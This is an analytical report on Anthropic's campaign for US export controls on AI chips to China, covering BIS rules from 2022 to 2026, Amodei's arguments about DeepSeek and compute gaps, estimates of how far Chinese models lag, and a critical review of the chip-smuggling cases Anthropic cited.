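# Anthropic's leaders on chip export controls and China

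## The US chip rules and what Anthropic has asked for

Anthropic is an American company that develops the Claude AI models. Since January 2025, the company and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, have urged the US government to keep the most advanced AI chips out of China. They argue that computing power largely determines who builds the strongest AI, and that democracies should build it before the Chinese Communist Party does. The US had already been restricting chip sales to China for more than two years by then, so most of Anthropic's requests are for changes to existing rules, often technical ones.

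### The chips and their makers

Training an AI model means adjusting billions of numbers, called parameters, until the model predicts its training data well. Nearly all of this work is multiplying large tables of numbers, and most of the multiplications can run at the same time. A graphics processing unit, or GPU, can do thousands of calculations at once, while an ordinary processor does only a handful. Data-centre GPUs add very fast memory and links that let thousands of chips work as one machine. Companies use the same chips to run a model after training it. People in the field call the computing power these chips supply "compute".

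Nvidia, a Californian company, designs the best-known AI chips, including the H100 and its successor, the H200. AMD, Google and Amazon design rivals. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures Nvidia's chips, using machines from the Dutch firm ASML and memory from a few suppliers such as Samsung and Micron. Almost every company in this supply chain is in the US or a friendly country, which is why American rules can be effective. China has its own designs, chiefly Huawei's Ascend series, but cannot buy ASML's most advanced machines.

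### The rules from 2022 to 2026

Export controls forbid selling listed goods abroad or require a government licence to do so. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. BIS released its first broad controls on advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment on 7 October 2022 and revised them a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The chip limits are performance figures, so companies can design chips that fall just below them, as Nvidia did with the H20, a weaker chip for the Chinese market.

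In November 2023 BIS began to consider who owns the buyer as well as where the buyer is. As Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains, an exporter needs a licence to ship advanced chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, even if the chips are going to Singapore. A Chinese firm that could not buy the chips could still rent time on them in somebody else's data centre in Malaysia, a practice known as remote access.

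The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which BIS issued in the last days of the Biden administration, was an attempt to deal with third countries in general. It sorted the world into three tiers:

- Tier 1 held close allies, which faced few restrictions.
- Tier 2 held most other countries. They could buy AI chips up to a cap.
- Tier 3 held adversaries such as China, which faced strict controls.

Exporters did not have to comply with most of the rule until 15 May 2025, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. That month, amid protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration's BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would write a replacement. But it left the text in the regulations, and for eighteen months exporters could not be sure which parts still applied. On 31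 May 2026 BIS had to issue guidance confirming that the 2023 ownership requirement was still in force.

Meanwhile, policy on individual chips moved back and forth. In April 2025 the administration required a licence for the H20, in effect a ban, but by July it had agreed to license sales. Until January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security reviewed applications to sell the H200, a much stronger chip, to China under a presumption of denial. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force from 15 January, replaced that presumption with case-by-case review, under fairly heavy conditions. A seller may not ship more than half as many of a chip to China and Macau as it ships to US customers. It must certify that the sale will not delay any American order, and an independent American laboratory must test samples before export. The buyer must screen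 its remote users. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Nvidia has since stopped selling the H200 under these licences, though it still earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China in its latest quarter.

The most recent rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, covers renting. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains how it works. Anywhere in the world, a seller now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, BIS's measure of raw speed. An H100 scores a little under 16,000, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. Data centres that pool their work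 over a network count as one, so an operator can't stay under the threshold by splitting a Chinese customer across them. The rule also covers data centres that start serving Chinese customers after buying their chips. Those already serving them above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for qualifying American-owned buyers. It also formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027, so the rule may change. Lawyers at Morrison Foerster consider some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier rental deals contestable.

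All of these rules govern hardware. In June 2026 the Commerce Department also placed controls on Anthropic's own models, but those are separate from the chip controls Anthropic has campaigned for.

Congress may soon write some of this into law. On 3 December 2026 the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, backed a set of chip bills for the first time, as Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relayed from Politico. Lawmakers had been trying since July to attach three of them to the annual defence bill, which Congress passes every year; Beijing's response then, in the words of the headline over Chow (2026), *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, was to call them a threat to supply chains. Faisal describes the versions on the table on 4 December:

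- The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales to China of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. It also covers remote access and would give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. The draft allows for inspections, company attestations or signals from the chip itself, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).
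- The MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking machines from ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and give partner countries 150 days to align their own controls.

None of the three was law by that date.

### Anthropic's requests in early 2025

Amodei's first public push for export controls came about a week before the AI Diffusion Rule. Amodei and Pottinger (2025), in *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage*, a Wall Street Journal op-ed of 6 January, called for strong controls alongside a domestic effort to develop AI. Matt Pottinger had been deputy national security adviser in the first Trump administration, and the op-ed was clearly aimed at the second. It predicted that by 2027 AI would probably be smarter than Nobel Prize winners across most fields of science and engineering. That date explains much of the urgency in Amodei's later arguments. His essay "On DeepSeek and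 Export Controls" followed later that month.

Anthropic's requests became specific on 6 March 2025, when the company answered a White House call for ideas on its AI Action Plan (Anthropic, 2025). It asked the government to control the H20. *AI Firm Calls on Trump to Tighten Chip Controls* (Export Compliance Daily, 2025) quotes its argument that training had changed. The H20 is worse than the H100 at the initial training of a model but very good at generating text. Developers now do a good deal of training by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that succeed. A chip that produces attempts quickly is therefore useful for training, regardless of its score on the measure BIS had used to set the limit. Anthropic also wanted countries to sign agreements with the US against chip smuggling before they could host certain large data centres.

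Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), dated 29 April, is the company's fullest statement of what it wanted from the rules. It "strongly supports" the AI Diffusion Rule and makes three main requests.

One of Anthropic's proposals would have loosened the rule by letting Tier 2 countries with secure data centres and sound controls of their own move up a tier or buy more chips if they signed a government-to-government agreement. Anthropic also wanted to require such an agreement before any country at high risk of smuggling could host a data centre with more than 50,000 American chips. Those countries would have to align their export controls with the US, act against smuggling and remote access for China, and stop their companies from working with the Chinese military.

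Anthropic also wanted BIS to lower the maximum order a Tier 2 buyer could place without a licence. The rule allowed orders below 1,700 H100s, worth about $40 million, without review and did not count them against the country's cap. In *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), a summary published the next day, Anthropic explained its concern that a smuggler could place repeated orders just under the limit. It did not say what the new limit should be. It thought the figure needed a proper analysis of smuggling risk against the burden on ordinary trade, and suggested leaving it to the End-User Review Committee, a body of officials from four government departments.

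The remaining request was for more money, analysts and monitoring at BIS, on the simple ground that nobody obeys a control that nobody enforces.

The comment opposes any pause in the rule, even to improve it. Anthropic argued that buyers use a delay to stockpile, and cited Chinese firms' reported orders for $16 billion worth of H20s, about 1.3 million chips, before the licence requirement took effect. The precedent is good but imperfect, because selling the H20 to China was legal at the time and Chinese firms only had to place orders. They were already barred from buying the chips covered by the AI Diffusion Rule, so they had to go through third countries to stockpile them. The comment lists several smuggling cases to show that this happens.

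Anthropic's comment also claimed that by 2027, countries limited to older, export-compliant chips could face training costs ten times higher than countries with current ones. It took the figure from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The gap would grow because the legal limit stays fixed while chips improve. But Anthropic also wrote that this improvement is a doubling every two years, which amounts to less than a sixfold gain in the five years from October 2022. A tenfold gap would require faster doubling or improvements in something besides chip speed.

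The comment also has an industrial aim that has little to do with China. Anthropic warned that without caps on foreign chip purchases, data centres would move overseas, as solar panel and battery production had, and that America could depend on foreign data centres within three to five years. It noted that American AI labs could not get all the chips they wanted. As one of those labs, Anthropic would presumably have had a better supply if foreign buyers were capped. This doesn't make the security argument wrong, but it gave the company a commercial interest in the part of the rule that America's partners disliked most.

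### From the Action Plan to "2028"

BIS shelved the rule within weeks, and Anthropic went back to arguing for controls in general. Co-founder Jack Clark made the case to a House committee on competition with China in June 2025. When the administration published its AI Action Plan in July, Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* welcomed much of it but called strict export controls a crucial next step. In September, Anthropic stopped serving companies more than half owned by firms from China and other countries where it does not offer its products. In December, Tarun Chhabra (2025) argued for controls before a Senate committee on Anthropic's behalf, saying that the Biden administration had not moved decisively or quickly enough.

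Amodei's language grew sharper once H200 sales to China became a possibility. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, days after BIS eased its policy, he compared selling such chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. The remark contained no new proposal, but it shows that he sees the sales as an arms control issue, where the usual commercial trade-offs do not apply.

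Anthropic made new proposals in *2028*, published on 14 May 2026. The paper describes two scenarios for that year, by which time the company expects AI that transforms economies and militaries. In the first, the US has closed the gaps in its export controls, the best American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of the best Chinese ones, and democracies use that lead to set the rules for AI. In the second, the US has left the gaps open or loosened its controls. Chinese models are only a few months behind, the Chinese state adopts them faster than America adopts its own, and Huawei and Alibaba sell cheap data centres across the developing world.

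Anthropic made three policy requests to reach the better outcome. It asked the government to close the loopholes in compute, which the paper lists as smuggled chips, foreign data centres and chipmaking equipment, and to pay for more enforcement. It also asked the government to act against distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities. Anthropic accuses Chinese labs of doing this to American models through thousands of fraudulent accounts. Finally, it asked the government to promote American AI hardware and models abroad.

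The paper adds distillation and export promotion to the three requests of April 2025. It also gives remote access much more weight than before because, as it notes, the Financial Times had reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their main models on restricted chips in Southeast Asia. The emphasis on exports is a change of tone, since a year earlier Anthropic had defended caps on how many chips most countries could buy.

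The two scenarios are illustrations, and both assume that export controls affect the size of the US lead. Tight controls bring a long lead in one, and loose controls bring near-parity in the other. The paper has no scenario in which the US tightens all its controls and China still catches up by 2028, with better algorithms or its own chips. Anthropic considers that possibility elsewhere in the paper and thinks it unlikely.

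The paper also criticizes Chinese labs for often releasing capable models as open-weight, which lets anyone download the trained parameters, run the model and remove its safeguards. In July 2026 Amodei clarified that he opposes selling chips to China but does not oppose open-weight models. He published his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" in September.

### Which requests became policy

Anthropic's requests have had mixed results. BIS required licences for the H20 a month after Anthropic asked it to, but the administration had reversed the change by July. The requests for Tier 2 agreements and a lower threshold became moot when BIS dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, and policy on the H200 went directly against the company's wishes. Congress decides each year whether to give BIS more money. Anthropic got much of what it wanted on remote access, because the November 2026 rule covers the practice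 that "2028" had objected to in May. The rule's threshold of about 760 H100s is less than half the 1,700 that Anthropic had called too generous, although the first figure limits rented access and the second limited purchases. The MATCH Act includes controls on servicing chipmaking equipment, which the paper also raised.

It is unclear whether Anthropic caused any of this. The company has said that many recommendations in the AI Action Plan reflect its March 2025 submission, but that is its own reading and covers the plan as a whole. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security said the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the remote-access rule. In the trade press, Dille's *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (2026) called the rule the first policy response to the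 scandal involving Nvidia's Jensen Huang, whom senators questioned in December about his company's compliance with export controls.

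## Amodei's argument from DeepSeek and the measured compute gap

In December 2024 and January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released two models that came close to the best American ones. V3 was a general language model that DeepSeek said cost about $5.6 million to train. R1 was V3 trained further to reason through problems step by step, as OpenAI's o1 did. Nvidia's share price fell about 17%. Much of the American industry had assumed that strong AI takes enormous numbers of chips. If DeepSeek could get this far on so little money and under US chip controls, the controls seemed to have failed.

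Amodei concluded in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that DeepSeek's success made chip export controls more important. His argument starts with how the cost of AI changes over time.

### Scaling, cheaper training and new methods

A model's performance improves smoothly as its developer spends more on training it, a regularity known as a scaling law. In Amodei's made-up example, a $1 million model solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. He thinks a tenfold increase in spending can be the difference between the skill of an undergraduate and that of someone with a PhD.

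The price of a given score also falls every year, because researchers keep getting more out of the same computation. If training becomes twice as efficient, the 40% model costs $5 million instead of $10 million. Amodei's team estimated in 2020 that better algorithms alone were worth a factor of 1.68 a year. By 2025 his guess for everything together, including better hardware, was about 4. *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), from the research organisation RAND, reports that algorithmic progress halves the compute needed for a given result every eight months and that hardware performance per dollar doubles every two years. That makes one and a half doublings plus half a doubling each year, or a factor of 4, which supports Amodei's guess.

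Finally, labs sometimes find something new to scale. Until 2023 they mostly scaled up training on internet text. In 2024 they began to add reinforcement learning in earnest. They were still spending so little on it that going from $100,000 to $1 million brought large gains. For a while, any lab with a good base model could build a good reasoning model. Amodei expected this "crossover point" to pass quickly as labs spent more.

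### Why Amodei thought DeepSeek was on trend

Amodei compared V3 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which cost "a few $10M's" to train and in his view was still clearly better. Anthropic had trained Sonnet 7 to 10 months before DeepSeek trained V3. With training costs falling by a factor of 4 a year, he expected a model as good as the American ones to cost three to four times less by then. V3 was also worse than those models, by perhaps a factor of 2 on the scaling curve. On that trend, a lab should have been able to train V3 for about an eighth of what the American models cost. DeepSeek's $6 million is on trend if the American model cost $48 million, and slightly above it if the American model cost less.

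Amodei rounded in his own favour. A factor of 4 a year comes to a factor of between 2.2 and 3.2 over 7 to 10 months. With those numbers, DeepSeek is on trend if Sonnet cost between $27 million and $38 million. That range still fits "a few $10M's", so his conclusion holds, but he did not publish the exact cost, so nobody outside Anthropic can finish the calculation.

The $6 million also covers only one training run. DeepSeek reportedly owned about 50,000 H100-generation Nvidia chips, worth around $1 billion, and Amodei guessed that the big American labs had only two to three times as many. If those numbers are right, DeepSeek was not especially short of compute, and he doubted that the controls had forced it to be efficient.

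Amodei argues that cheaper training makes chips matter more. When training gets cheaper, labs spend as much as before, or more, and get a better model. Once an efficiency trick spreads, it raises every lab's score, and a lab with ten times the compute is still 20 points ahead in his example. This only shows that cheaper training preserves the advantage of having more chips. His stronger claim, that chips matter more than before, depends on DeepSeek having shown that China has engineers who can compete with America's. If talent isn't holding China back, chips are the main obstacle left.

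### Bipolar and unipolar worlds

Amodei expected that building AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and that it would most likely happen in 2026 or 2027. He expected American companies to have the chips. If China had them too, the world would be "bipolar", with both countries running what he calls a country of geniuses in a datacenter. He did not expect that balance to hold, because China could direct more of its talent and money to military uses and, with its industrial base, might take a commanding lead in everything.

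Amodei argued that if China could not get the chips, the world would be "unipolar", at least for a time, and only the US and its allies would have such systems. Because AI can help build better AI, they might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. He concluded that well-enforced export controls are the most important factor in whether the world becomes unipolar. He added that the controls are meant to prevent military dominance, and that China should still share in the medical and scientific benefits.

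The argument depends on the difference between tens of thousands of chips and millions. Amodei thought the controls were never meant to stop a company from getting 50,000. He argued that smugglers can hide $1 billion of trade, but hardly $100 billion. That seems right for chips that have to cross a border, but it doesn't apply to chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which he did not discuss.

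His figures also imply a limit on how long a unipolar world could last. If costs fall by a factor of 4 a year, a model that costs $20 billion today will cost $1.25 billion in two years, roughly what DeepSeek's chips had reportedly cost. Part of that fall comes from better hardware, which China might not be able to buy. At RAND's rate for algorithms alone, the same fall would take nearly three years. Controls would therefore delay a given capability by two or three years, unless AI speeds up its own development enough for the leader to pull away. Amodei raised this possibility but did not estimate how likely it is.

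### The training compute gap

Anthropic's main numerical evidence that controls were working came from Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models. In April 2025, Anthropic summarised Epoch's finding as follows: since late 2021, American labs had increased their training compute about fivefold a year, and Chinese labs only threefold. At those rates, the ratio between them would be multiplied by five thirds each year, reaching 2.8 times its starting size after two years and 4.6 times after three.

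Epoch's unrounded rates are 4.8 and 2.9, and it compared China with all other countries together, not with the US alone. It had to estimate the training compute of 11 important models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from their benchmark scores. It also warned that its coverage of Chinese models may be worse, and its data stop in January 2025. Epoch tried other ways of fitting the trend as well. The yearly rates differ only modestly, but the differences compound, as the last two columns show:

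| Epoch's method | China, growth per year | Other countries, growth per year | Gap after two years | Gap after three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten largest models, preferred fit | 2.9x | 4.8x | 2.7 times wider | 4.5 times wider |
| Largest model only | 3.1x | 4.2x | 1.8 times wider | 2.5 times wider |
| Ten largest models, fit with the best statistical score | 3.5x | 4.3x | 1.5 times wider | 1.9 times wider |

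The gap widens on every method, so I would not read too much into the exact figure.

The bigger problem is that export controls, which Anthropic wrote had "seemingly slowed" the Chinese labs, can't have started the slowdown. Epoch's preferred fit puts its start in October 2021 and the alternative puts it in April 2021, but the first broad chip controls came in October 2022. The controls may well have prevented a recovery, but Epoch allowed each trend at most one break, so its fit would not show a second effect a year later.

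### China's own chips

In the same comment, Anthropic compared Huawei's Ascend 910C with Nvidia's GB200 and found that the Huawei chip does half as much computing per watt. The 910C was only 14% better on this measure than Huawei's 2019 chip, while Nvidia had improved by 167% since 2020. But computing per watt is not the most informative measure, because a lab with spare power can run more of the worse chips if it can get them, and Anthropic itself counts cheap, abundant energy among China's strengths.

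Output matters more. In "2028", Anthropic cited forecasts, based on Huawei's and Nvidia's product plans, that Huawei would make 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The forecasts leave out China's other chip designers and the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. Still, only a very large error could account for the 25-fold gap forecast for 2026.

Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*, an analysis of US AI policy from early 2025, attributes the limits on Huawei's chip production partly to a lack of ASML's most advanced machines. SMIC, the Chinese company that manufactures the chips, has to print each pattern in several passes on older machines, which adds steps and produces more defective chips. Anthropic put SMIC's share of usable chips at 20%, unchanged in five years, while Rhodium cited a Financial Times report that SMIC had raised it to 40% within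 a year. Memory is another bottleneck, but Huawei had time to stockpile it because the press reported on planned US controls six months before they took effect.

Leaders of Chinese labs mostly agree that they are short of chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, called the embargo on high-end chips his company's main constraint and estimated that Chinese labs might need up to four times as much computing power as American ones for the same result. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who described the effect of getting restricted American chips as "huge, really huge". *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites people familiar with the matter as saying that Moonshot AI, another leading Chinese lab, expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all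 its overseas compute. Executives who want the rules relaxed have some reason to stress the shortage, but a company planning for fewer releases gains little by exaggerating it.

### Whether scarcity helps China

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) presents the main case against Amodei's view. It argues that engineers who can't get more chips have to use the ones they have efficiently, while American engineers with plenty of compute feel less pressure to. China will also "inevitably" learn to make leading chips of its own, and will then have both the chips and the efficient methods. On this view, the US should try to stay ahead by investing at home, because trying to hold China back can backfire.

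On efficiency, RAND replied that American labs also work constantly to cut costs, and that if having less compute produced better ideas, small startups would be leading the field. Scarcity encourages research but also limits it, because finding an improvement takes many experiments, most of which fail and all of which use chips. Anthropic makes the same point in "2028" and adds that the effect will grow as AI models do more of the research. A lab with more compute finds more improvements, and each one multiplies what the lab can do with its compute.

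I find this argument convincing about who makes discoveries, but less so about who benefits from them. Methods spread, and a lab that is catching up doesn't have to repeat all the failed experiments. Scarcity also hasn't stopped Chinese labs from improving their methods. In November 2026, for example, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model that the company says performs like models three or four times its size.

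The argument that controls speed up China's self-reliance in chipmaking is harder to dismiss. Rhodium Group observed that Washington had stopped disputing this effect and had come to accept it as a drawback. Dutch and Japanese toolmakers use the same argument against a ban on servicing their machines in China, because they expect Chinese engineers to take over the work. Anthropic replies that Beijing was investing heavily in chips years before the controls, and that the cloud executive it quotes dismissed the idea that imports would slow self-sufficiency. Neither point settles much, since controls can speed up a programme that began before them, and the executive's company wants to buy the chips.

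Huawei's forecast output is better evidence for Anthropic's position. China may be building its chip industry faster than it would without export controls, but Nvidia is growing faster than China's industry. How much China's faster buildup matters depends on when powerful AI arrives. If it arrives by 2027 or 2028, a Chinese chip industry that catches up in the 2030s will be too late to affect who builds it first. If it takes another fifteen years, the US will have given up sales and influence and may face a stronger competitor by then.

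Export controls also take time to have an effect, so the Chinese models of 2026 are a fairer test of them than DeepSeek's earlier models were. DeepSeek bought its first 10,000 advanced chips before the US restricted them, and it trained V3 on the H800, a chip that Nvidia designed to comply with the 2022 rules and that BIS did not ban until October 2023. RAND therefore thought V3 offered little evidence about whether working controls would succeed. According to Rhodium, BIS officials expected the effect to become clearer as Nvidia's Blackwell chips spread through data centres outside China, where they would dominate by 2026.

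### How far behind Chinese models were in 2026

CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, estimated that DeepSeek V4 was about 8 months behind the American frontier, based on which test problems each model solved. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 looked only about 2 months behind. I trust CAISI's figure more because the centre committed to its tests in advance and included some that are not public.

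Other estimates are percentages and sound much smaller. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026) reports a 2.7% gap from Stanford's AI Index. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June, down from an average of 10 to 15% over the previous year. Percentages depend heavily on the test. In CAISI's results, DeepSeek V4 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both scored 96% on one mathematics competition, but on a private software test V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. When the best models get nearly everything right on a test, the percentage gap between them is small however much their abilities differ.

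Then, on 16 July, Moonshot released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat Anthropic's and OpenAI's newest models at front-end coding on Arena, a site that ranks models. A week later, the joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well behind the best American models at hacking. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models averaged between 28 and 29. In 41 attempts to exploit software flaws, K3 never took full control of the target, while the best American models did so about 20 times. These tests are preliminary and cover only one field, but they show that a model can place high in a public ranking without having reached parity.

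Longer-run estimates agree fairly well. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. It estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, have trailed the best closed ones by four months. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute put the gap for open models at four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. The lead seems to have been about four to eight months in mid-2026, and it was not growing.

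### Failing controls or leaking controls

A lead this short is less damaging to Amodei's argument than it looks, because progress is so fast that even a large gap in compute gives a fairly short lead. In January 2025, on Epoch's preferred trend, Chinese labs were about two years from using as much training compute as labs elsewhere already did. With their compute growing 2.9 times a year, that is roughly an eightfold gap. But their algorithms were also improving, by a factor of about 2.8 a year at RAND's rate. Multiplying the two rates gives a combined gain of about eightfold a year, so a lab with an eighth of the compute would be only about a year behind.

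That doesn't explain why the lead was shorter than a year, or why it didn't grow while the compute gap apparently did. One explanation is that the controls are failing, because chips matter less than Amodei thinks or Chinese labs have learned to do without them. Anthropic's explanation is that chips matter as much as ever, but Chinese labs get around the controls by smuggling chips, renting them abroad and using distillation to copy what American labs worked out with their own. Both explanations could easily be partly true. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* that analysts think distillation is not the only explanation.

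The size of the lead doesn't show which of these explanations is right, since both predict a small lead. Supporters of controls can also credit a large lead to the controls and blame a small one on leaks. To test whether leaks are the cause, the US would have to close them and see whether the lead grows. Anthropic has at least committed itself to a specific figure for the lead, 12 to 24 months.

Something like this test began in November 2026, when the remote-access rule took effect as American labs were getting better at blocking distillation. Z.AI has already missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship model. One of The Business Times' sources blamed this partly on the new safeguards against distillation and said the chip rule could push the release into 2027. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models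 could fall up to nine months behind. That gap would be larger than most estimates for mid-2026 but smaller than Anthropic's 12 months.

Amodei's forecast of powerful AI by 2026 or 2027 could still come true in the next year. He correctly expected the gap in chips to grow. But he also expected that several companies would be able to build good reasoning models only for a short time, and nearly two years later DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.AI are still building them. In January 2025 he estimated that DeepSeek's model was 7 to 10 months behind US models, and in May 2026 CAISI estimated that its successor was 8 months behind.

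## Reported chip smuggling and Nvidia's reply

Anthropic's April 2025 comment on the AI Diffusion Rule offered some evidence that chips were getting past export controls, as we would expect if leaks explain why the American lead stayed short. The weakest of that evidence started a public dispute between Anthropic and Nvidia.

### Baby bumps and lobsters

Anthropic wrote in a comment that smugglers were getting round export controls by "hiding processors in prosthetic baby bumps" and packing GPUs with live lobsters. It published a summary of the comment on 30 April, and Nvidia responded almost at once. A spokesperson said American firms should innovate rather than tell "tall tales" about smuggling "large, heavy, and sensitive electronics" in this way. Nvidia also accused Anthropic of trying to "manipulate regulators to capture victory in AI" (Nolan, 2025, *Nvidia slams Anthropic for telling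 ‘tall tales’*). Anthropic stood by its comment and replied that national security mattered more than any single company's interest.

Both incidents happened. Combs's *How lobsters and prosthetic baby bumps entered the AI chip debate* traces Anthropic's footnotes to two articles in the computer press. One, from December 2022, reports that Chinese customs officers stopped a woman at the Gongbei crossing, next to Macau. She said she was five or six months pregnant but looked almost due. She had taped 202 Intel processors and nine iPhones under a false belly. TechSpot's *Woman tries to enter China with over 200 Intel CPUs* identified the processors from a photograph as a type that fits ordinary desktop computers.

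The lobster article dates from November 2023, but the seizure took place on 28 April. Hong Kong Customs (2023) reported that its officers stopped a private car, declared empty, on its way to the bridge to Zhuhai and Macau, and found 280 kg of live lobsters and 70 graphics cards in the boot, worth about HK$600,000 ($76,500) in all. Tom's Hardware's *Smugglers Hid 70 Graphics Cards Among 617 Pounds of Live Lobster* relayed a guess, based on the customs photograph, that the cards were Nvidia Quadro K2200s, an entry-level model from 2014 with 4 gigabytes of memory, compared with 80 in an H100. The motive was probably to avoid tax, since Hong Kong has no sales tax and the mainland charges up to 13%. People smuggle all sorts of electronics across the border for this reason.

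Nvidia was wrong to call the smuggling stories tall tales, but Anthropic was also wrong to present them as examples of evading the AI chip controls, because those controls don't cover any of the hardware involved. Nvidia's remark about size is only partly right. A full Blackwell system is about as big as a car, as Combs notes, but Nvidia also sells the H100 as a single card that fits in a suitcase.

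### The Korean and Singaporean cases

Anthropic's comment also cites two larger cases. In one, which it calls a major operation, smugglers sent 53,000 banned American chips to China through a South Korean company. The chips were worth $12 million, or about $226 each. The same document prices 1,700 H100s at about $40 million, or $23,500 each, roughly a hundred times as much.

The chips were cheap because they weren't AI chips. Anthropic's own source, Tom's Hardware's *Chip smuggling operation that sent 53,000 banned American chips to China*, explains that they convert analog signals to digital ones, and that governments restrict them because they could be used in weapons. The smuggling also began in August 2020, more than two years before the US first restricted AI chips broadly. Anthropic also seems to have paired the number of restricted chips with the value of all the chips in the case.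 TechSpot's *South Korean company smuggled $11.6 million worth of US-made chips into China* values the 53,000 restricted chips at $8.8 million. The $11.6 million covers all 96,000 chips, including 43,000 that needed no permit.

According to Asia Business Daily's *Domestic Dealer Company Smuggling 'Semiconductor IC Chips' to China Caught by Customs*, official distributors sold only to buyers who confirmed they were the final user and promised not to re-export. A dealer therefore had a telecoms equipment developer order more chips than it needed, and took the surplus. The Korea Times' *2 Koreans caught for suspected smuggling of US chips to China* (2024) reports 144 air shipments over three years, all disguised as samples. The method matters more than the chips because a seller of AI servers who relies on the buyer's word about the final user could be deceived in the same way.

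In March 2025, Singapore prosecutors told a court that a server fraud case involved $390 million of transactions. They had charged three men with deceiving Dell and Supermicro, two American server makers, about where the servers would end up. Anthropic wrote that the prosecutors had alleged a $390 million scheme to transfer servers with Nvidia chips to DeepSeek, but they had not gone that far. The Edge Malaysia's *Singapore prosecutors say US server fraud case involves US$390m of transactions* (2025) and The Star's *Three charged with fraud that media linked to Nvidia chips* (2025) both attribute the link to DeepSeek to Singapore media.

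In the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam* (2025), the Singaporean minister said that the servers had gone on to Malaysia and "may contain Nvidia chips", but that he did not know for certain whether Malaysia was the final destination. He declined to speculate when a reporter asked about DeepSeek. In its comment eight weeks later, Anthropic presented a press report's claim as a prosecutor's allegation.

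Chua (2026), in *Nvidia chips case*, reports that executives of the Aperia Group, a Singaporean technology business, allegedly told Dell, Supermicro and Asus between November 2023 and February 2025 that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers. The police have barred the sale of a bungalow worth about S$55 million. In November 2026 prosecutors charged a fifth person, over 917 servers that two other companies bought from Aperia in 41 transactions, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). Six companies also face charges. The reported charges are for fraud, fraudulent trading and money laundering, because Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls. Prosecutors can therefore win by proving that the buyers lied, without establishing where the servers went.

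### The Supermicro case and other investigations

Much stronger evidence came in March 2026, when the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* announced an indictment of Wally Liaw, a co-founder and board member of Supermicro; Steven Chang, who managed its Taiwan office; and Willy Sun, a contractor. Fortune (2026) reported that the servers in the case held Nvidia's H200 chips and its B200 chips, which are from the Blackwell generation.

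Prosecutors allege that a company in South-East Asia posed as the customer. The servers went through Taiwan to South-East Asia, where the conspirators allegedly repackaged them and sent them on to China with false documents. To satisfy auditors, they allegedly filled a warehouse with thousands of dummy servers. A later Fortune (2026) article reports that they used hair dryers to peel shipping labels off the real packages, then stuck the labels on the fakes.

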